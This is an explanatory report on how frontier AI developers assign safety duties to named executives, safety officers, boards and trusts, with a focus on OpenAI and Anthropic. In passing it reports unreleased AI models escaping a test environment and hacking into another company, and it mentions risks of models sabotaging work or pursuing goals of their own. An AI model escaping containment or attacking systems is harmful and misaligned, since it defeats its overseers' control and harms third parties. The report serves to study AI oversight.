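# Named safety executives and board oversight duties at frontier AI developers

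## What it means to hold an AI company's leaders to a safety duty

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan for the possibility that their own models will help someone make a biological weapon or will act against the people running them. They also mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. AI safety therefore depends partly on the chief executive who approves a release, the safety officer who may have to agree, and the directors who oversee them both. Holding these people to a safety duty means that they must take care before anyone is harmed, that somebody can check whether they did, and that they face consequences if they did not.

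What counts as "frontier" AI changes as models improve, and there is more than one way to define it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines it by the computing power used in training. OpenAI uses the statute's definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The company's older, voluntary policy does not depend on any computing threshold.

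That older policy is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it must do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and claims in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 adopters after Anthropic and trace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union to these frameworks.

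The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks both list dangers, set a threshold for each, specify the safeguards required at that threshold, and set rules on who decides. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" when it could create a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards on a High model before deploying it, and on a Critical model while still developing it.

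Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines its thresholds largely by the human work an AI could do. One threshold covers AI that could stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Another covers AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's legal framework includes the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory numbers to separate compliance documents.

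### From capability test to deployment decision

A deployment decision is a choice to release a model, or to run it inside the company in a way that can affect outsiders. Internal use counts because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, practical use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

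OpenAI staff first run automated tests on every model that the Preparedness Framework covers and send the results, in a Capabilities Report, to a panel called the Safety Advisory Group. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or calls for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, staff identify how the harm could occur in this deployment, choose safeguards against each route, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work. They record this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. The panel then recommends deployment, requests more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

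For example, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first model it had put there. OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. It has since held back a later version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

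Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. However, a public release that is significantly more capable than anything it has already analysed calls for a separate analysis. The decision on a Risk Report also covers the development and deployment plans that follow from it.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes | Staff who compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | In-house experts who draft the Risk Report |
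| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person charged with seeing that the policy is followed |
| Can overrule | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees with no financial stake), whose approval is necessary in one special case |

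OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its advisory group, with members serving one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. The group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster". Anthropic's arrangement is tighter on paper, because the chief executive has to share the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. But the board and the Trust normally receive the Risk Report after those two have approved it, and the policy contains no express procedure for reversing their decision, though the board may be able to do so under its ordinary powers.

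If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because rival models already pose much the same danger, both its board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. OpenAI also allows itself to loosen safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its conditions do not include a board vote, but it must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

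These steps require more judgment than they may appear to. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment. Anthropic (2026) admitted, in the running history of its policy, that ruling out one AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Who makes these judgments therefore matters much more than it would if the thresholds were clear-cut.

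### Responsibility, blame and repair

People arguing about accountability tend to conflate three questions: who has the job of preventing a harm, who deserves blame once it has happened, and who must put it right. Philosophers call the job of prevention forward-looking responsibility, because a person has it before anything goes wrong, and they call blame backward-looking responsibility. A person may have to put a harm right even if preventing it was not their job and they are not to blame.

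Suppose a chief executive approves a release based on a careful report, a user gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen, and people die. The chief executive did the job properly and may not deserve blame, but the families still need help, and the company may well owe it to them. If an engineer had hidden a bad test result, the engineer would be to blame despite never being in charge of the release. If the chief executive had resigned the month before the deaths, the successor would be responsible for repairing the harm but would not be at fault for it.

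Forward-looking responsibility can rest on a company rather than a person. OpenAI's legal framework assigns compliance with the California act to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. A company can pay a fine, but it takes a particular person to read a report or fail to read it. Much of the case for a named safety executive, an identified person whose job carries responsibility for a developer's safety duties, is that everyone knows in advance whom to question afterwards. Naming someone does little by itself for the people who were hurt. Restorative accountability tries to address this by starting from who they are, what they need and who must meet those needs.

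People who investigate air crashes and hospital deaths are wary of blaming individuals because, in their experience, disasters seldom have a single cause. A tired pilot throws the wrong switch, but somebody placed two identical switches side by side, and somebody else filed away last year's report of the same slip. If the airline fires the pilot, the next one faces the same panel. Staff who expect punishment also keep quiet about near misses. The worry is that "the system failed" is a convenient conclusion for the executives who built the system, especially when the immediate mistake was made by software.

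This disagreement has already arisen over the July breach. OpenAI emphasised that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him dismissing the talk of rogue machines and calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Culture is also a systemic cause, and his suit reportedly targets the company, so he has not exactly chosen individual blame over systemic explanation. The two are compatible in any case, since an investigator can find that the cause was a badly designed test environment and still want to know whose job it was to get the environment right.

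Aviation and medicine have reached a compromise called just culture. Organisations do not punish honest mistakes, because they want people to report them, but they do punish recklessness, deliberate violations and concealment.

### When a duty binds

A safety framework can contain a great many sentences with the word "will" in them and leave a leader free to do as he or she likes. A duty binds its holder if it passes four tests:

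- someone other than the holder can enforce it;
- the holder cannot rewrite it alone;
- the holder receives the information needed to perform it;
- a breach has a consequence.

Voluntary policies are weakest on outside enforcement. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers assess procedure rather than the quality of decisions, and the policy gives them no power to stop a release. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

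The law can sometimes enforce a voluntary promise indirectly. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order safe testing and development and to make the company pay for its violations. No court has tested the allegations. If the consumer claim succeeded, an attorney general could hold a company to what it chose to tell the public about its safety work.

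Changes to these safety policies matter because the companies make them so often. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, so the two officers cannot change their own duties by themselves. Some amendments have still been convenient for the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of company insider from the threats its security standard covers.

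OpenAI's rule on changes is looser. The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the leadership decides on them, as with a release, unless the board steps in. OpenAI said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, having just determined that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI placed Astra at that level two weeks later.

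There is a decent argument for letting companies revise their safety policies. Early versions of Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic's defence, as Williams and Freund report it, was partly that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals, and partly that the old rule gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but now favour it on balance, because they prefer candour to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. They also think Anthropic could have added firmer commitments without giving up much, such as requiring board sign-off before it deploys models above a certain capability. The point about incentives is awkward for anyone who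 wants duties as rigid as possible, because the person who must declare the danger also bears the consequences of declaring it.

The information test applies to overseers as well as executives. Directors with the power to halt a release cannot use it if they learn of the danger only afterward. OpenAI gives its Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports, which helps a committee that already suspects a problem. Anthropic sends its board quarterly updates on reported violations of the policy and promptly notifies it of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

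Both companies promise "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when an employee's report of a violation proves true, but neither specifies what the action would be. Anthropic may tell the public about a serious breach but does not commit to doing so. Much of the remaining penalty is embarrassment, which still matters. Williams and Freund argue that the old pause commitment increased the reputational damage from releasing a model without safeguards, and that a published report conceding high risk while justifying the release will not provoke the same reaction.

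People who agree that leaders should have safety duties disagree about how to make those duties binding. Some favor safety roles that companies create voluntarily, because insiders know the work and can act early. Others want independent boards and trusts to have power over releases. A third group thinks only legislation will work, since it can bind every developer at once. Advocates of personal penalties want executives to risk their own money, careers or liberty. Those who put repair first would start with the people harmed and work back to what leaders owe them. Delaware company law already requires directors and officers to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to the warnings that reach them.

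## Safety officers named by the companies themselves

The best argument for leaving safety duties to a company's own officers is that they can read the evidence. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold at which it considers AI to be dramatically speeding up AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. In Anthropic's worked example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold in the same time. Telling whether this is happening requires knowing how unreleased models score and estimating how fast the researchers would have moved without AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's private data and interviewed its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI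 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. A government official working from the public version would have had much less information.

Insiders can also act quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

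Companies can also revise their own rules as models change. Anthropic's board once had to approve the company's safety tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped this requirement in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. A legislature that wrote a particular test into a statute would have the same problem and take longer to fix it.

Anthropic has some evidence that a policy it imposed on itself changed what it did. It says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, which it needed to meet its own "ASL-3" standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies also imitate each other's responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes,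 those companies took much more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits it reasonably well.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives the power to refuse a release to its Responsible Scaling Officer, whom its policy describes only as a designated member of staff. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, in the post. In a November 2026 statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work but did not mention the officer's title. The policy has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer, how long the officer serves, or who the officer reports to.

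The officer's main power is to decide with the chief executive whether to approve each Risk Report. Both receive the draft along with colleagues' criticism of its methods and evidence. Once they approve it, they must promptly send the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can see what the company's own experts doubted.

Anthropic has not written down what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. The natural reading is that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto. But chief executives can usually replace staff, so the veto may depend on the chief executive's willingness to keep an officer who uses it.

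The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, checks that safety work has enough resources, decides what unclear passages mean, and proposes amendments. The same person therefore interprets, applies and helps rewrite the rules, and receives complaints about breaches. Anthropic has given the post to founders who know the research well and presumably own a good deal of the company, whereas banks try to keep their chief risk officers apart from the people whose decisions they check.

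Some rules limit what Anthropic's officer and chief executive can keep to themselves. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic restricted access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. Those staff still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to assess the risk. The reviewers see everything except what the law requires the company to withhold. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them.

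### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised only a way to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can now choose among recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. When the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

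The policy contains no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, although he shares every major decision with the officer. An employee could choose the executive who does not report to the officer, but that person may well report to the chief executive. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect whoever made the complaint from retaliation, but does not specify in the policy who will investigate.

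Anthropic keeps its detailed procedure for reporting breaches of its safety policy in a separate document. In early 2026 it updated the document to add reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, a group that supports AI industry whistleblowers, found that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, and that research partners and evaluators seem able to use the channel. The procedure covers only breaches of the safety policy, so employees who suspect other illegal conduct have to use a different one.

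Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This may protect the public more than the hotline does, because an employee who can't get a concern addressed inside the company can leave and publicly explain why.

### Officers at other companies

Besides its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI has a head of preparedness, who runs the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities and plans safeguards. Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, took the post in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to other work in 2024. The company advertised for a new head in December 2025, offering $555,000 plus equity, and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. This turnover is not reassuring in a post meant to give the company a steady view of danger. Like the advisory group, a head of preparedness who objects to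 a release can only try to persuade the chief executive or a designee.

Google DeepMind relies on councils for safety oversight. Shane Legg, a co-founder, was leading its AGI Safety Council in 2025, and a separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the company's research and products. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level cannot go on general release until the relevant corporate body finds its safety case adequate. On paper this is stricter than OpenAI's condition, because the reviewers must approve the release as well as advise on it. But the public cannot tell in advance which body will be responsible for a particular model.

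Meta, xAI and Microsoft disclose less about individuals. In their 2025 frameworks, Meta left decisions to an unnamed leadership team, and xAI planned to assign an owner to each area of risk. Microsoft gave the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Its best-known official in the field is Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, but the framework does not give the decision to her alone. The table uses the 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and the companies may have changed the details since.

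| Company | Name or title | Power to stop a release | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; Jared Kaplan from October 2024, current holder not named in the policy | Must approve with the chief executive; no rule for disagreement | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness (Dylan Scandinaro, hired February 2026); Safety Advisory Group | None; the group recommends and the chief executive or a designee decides | The group advises OpenAI's leadership; the head's line is not in the framework |
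| Google DeepMind | Councils, including the AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg | The relevant body must find the safety case adequate | Undisclosed for a given model |
| Meta | Unnamed leadership team | Can require more tests or safeguards before approval | Undisclosed |
| xAI | An owner for each area of risk, unnamed | None stated | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Decide on deployment | Undisclosed |

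Anthropic is the only company in the table that expressly gives one officer a share in the final decision. At most of the others, a regulator or a victim's lawyer would first have to find out who took part in the decision.

### What outside raters make of them

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These overall grades also cover matters such as present-day harms, so they are at best a rough guide to whether a safety officer could hold back a model.

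SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks more closely at risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Later that year its researchers published scores for twelve companies, ranging from 8% to 35%, based on 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. A company that adopted every good practice found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

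METR's comparison of safety frameworks, by contrast, records which elements the companies have in common, including conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability, but does not grade the frameworks. Readers can use it to check whether a company has an accountability process, though two companies that both have one can give the person in charge very different powers.

SaferAI had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 in October 2024 for replacing specific thresholds and tests with more general ones. The much larger rewrite of February 2026 came after all of these scores.

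### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

The main objection to safety officers appointed by their own companies is that a company can rewrite the rules it sets for itself. The clearest example is Anthropic's old pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

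The pledge always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, who describe these changes, report that many people nevertheless took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

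Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, and Anthropic must match them before going on. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

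Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. Competitors tend to keep secret the evidence Anthropic needs about them, and Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell whether the conditions hold.

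Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap partly replace the pledge. The Roadmap is a list of goals that Anthropic sets and grades for itself. In February 2026, for example, it committed to building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October, nearly three months early. The method is a real safeguard with a testable standard, and Anthropic itself tested whether it met that standard.

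Anthropic gave reasons for the change beyond the worry about losing ground to careless rivals. It had expected its thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous. Instead, its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. It also cited slow government action and the possibility that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards. Anthropic argued that defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply with them easily would have defeated their purpose.

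These are decent reasons, and the last is better than critics tend to allow, but the timing of the change is uncomfortable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had needed subjective judgments to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an AI research threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to set out how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, when Anthropic could no longer be sure which side of the threshold it was on, version 3.0 replaced it with a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic published a report on sabotage by the model anyway, so it was hardly hiding the problem.

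Kaplan, whom Anthropic had put in charge of enforcing the policy in 2024, publicly defended the change, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post that quotes the remark, notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, but acknowledges that the timing does not prove causation.

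Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included version 3 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei replied with his own list, including a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei insists that the people who run Anthropic now would stop if they came to believe AI could not be built safely. Choices like the delay and the refusal are evidence about those people, but a rule matters most when the people in charge are replaced or change their minds.

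### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic's officers had to apply the new rules within months. On 8 July 2026 the company revised the AI research threshold again. Under the revision, the threshold was not crossed if the overall rate of progress was steady or falling, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The August Risk Report concluded that progress had sped up by less than the factor of two required to cross the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

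Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although McCandlish had promised a fuller report within weeks. The finding may have appeared first in the prospectus because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors there.

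This could be read as support for Anthropic's reasoning. Once a finding no longer threatened to stop the company's work, its leaders made it, relying on a forecast without waiting for proof. A critic would reply that the finding was easy to make because it had so few consequences. The policy now calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and regular reports on both. Anthropic had previously promised that, at its higher safety levels, it would build defences strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing a model. The policy now only recommends such defences to the industry.

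METR, an outside reviewer, checked the officers' judgment but could not overrule it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify.

Anthropic has stronger controls on who can change the rules, because the board must approve amendments in consultation with the Trust. However, the company does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no chance to object first. A notice period of a month or two would be a small burden, and the company could keep an exception for urgent improvements.

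Even a safety officer with access to everything the company knows may be approving plans based on outdated figures. This can happen without anyone concealing information, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic told investors in November that it had, in the past, failed to notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.

The policy also attaches no consequence to a bad decision. An officer who follows every step and approves a report that proves disastrously wrong has not breached it, since the annual outside review covers only procedure. Anthropic's pause that month was similarly voluntary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models so that safety work could catch up. The company chose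 a 14-day waiting period, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Under the policy, its leaders could shorten that wait or resume releases without asking the board.

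## Boards, safety committees and trusts with power over a release

If a company's leaders can loosen their own safety rules, the obvious remedy is to let someone else refuse a release. That person should have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic's accounts show why. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, Anthropic could survive a delayed model, but its chief executive and shareholders still have a strong reason to want models released on schedule.

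The people who would suffer from a dangerous release mostly have no say in the company, but an overseer who gains nothing from the release can weigh their interests without giving up any money. Anthropic makes a similar case in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It wanted its directors to have the right incentives when they balance profit against its public purpose, above all in decisions whose effects reach far beyond the company.

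Outsiders have drawbacks too, because they depend on the people they oversee for information and may not have enough support to make a decision stick. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and clients then asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Investors presumably liked that answer, but it might concern anyone who wants overseers to be able to remove a chief executive over safety.

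### The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT, which is a public benefit corporation: a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26%. The Foundation also holds special shares that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Its holding is worth close to $200 billion, so it is a large investor as well as an overseer.

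This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise. Their terms are in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets as intended and prioritised safety.

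Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, counts 20 concessions. It thinks the most important is that, on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh what a delay would cost shareholders against the danger to the public.

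The limit is strict, but the mission is broad enough that a director who sincerely believes a model will help millions of people has good reason to release it soon. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prospect of profit encouraged that belief. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, claims that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. If so, directors who consult only the mission have less guidance on when to delay a release.

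Other terms protect the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control. Leaders of both organisations must meet regularly with the attorneys general, and California's attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI's leaders cannot change these terms on their own, although they largely can change the Preparedness Framework.

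### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee of the board in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University;
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora;
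- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general;
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed its concerns.

OpenAI's restructuring agreements made its Safety and Security Committee a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety and security practices in the development and deployment of models, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in that area. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. Stokel-Walker notes that it can do so even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee can therefore disagree with the chief executive's judgment without showing that anyone broke the rules.

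OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework before the restructuring. The framework lists the committee's powers to review decisions and require reports, but not its power to stop a deployment. The committee has nevertheless used its authority. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested two delays.

The agreements require the committee's chair to sit only on the nonprofit's board, but give the chair the right to observe the company's board meetings. Kolter, the chair, can therefore follow the company's discussions without owing a duty to its shareholders.

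### Shared directors, missing staff and an unpublished contract

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements require these nine to take annual training on their duties to each organisation, a modest safeguard against such a large conflict of interest. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said of the shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

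Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is chief executive of Sierra, which the *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI partner. The same review cites evidence from the Musk lawsuit that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad safety decision, but they weaken the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent, especially since the board itself decides which outside interests compromise a director's independence.

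The agreements gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move, since it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. This seems a little ungenerous, because a director who can question the technical evidence is useful whatever the motive for appointing him. A better complaint is that Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes to have the Foundation remove a company director, assuming a simple majority is enough, and those votes would have to come from people who sit on that director's board.

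The committee may also be short of staff. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. By early September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone was working full-time on oversight for the Foundation, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors, so without their own staff they have to rely on the company to explain its tests.

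In the Musk case, Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. This is accurate about who runs the tests, but it leaves out the Foundation's committee, which is supposed to check them. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face breach, although it had hired a new head of preparedness only that February. If this is right, the committee has lost one of its better sources of information.

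The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is unpublished, so outsiders don't know what OpenAI counts as a safety and security matter. Releasing a model that can break into computer systems presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether resuming an internal test or signing a military contract does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon. It also wants confirmation that the committee's rights would remain in force after a public share sale, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

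The campaign went through the agreements term by term. The table gives some of its findings from early September, before Christiano's appointment.

| Term | Not For Private Gain's assessment |
|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant, given the Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| Committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant, but OpenAI has not disclosed the terms |
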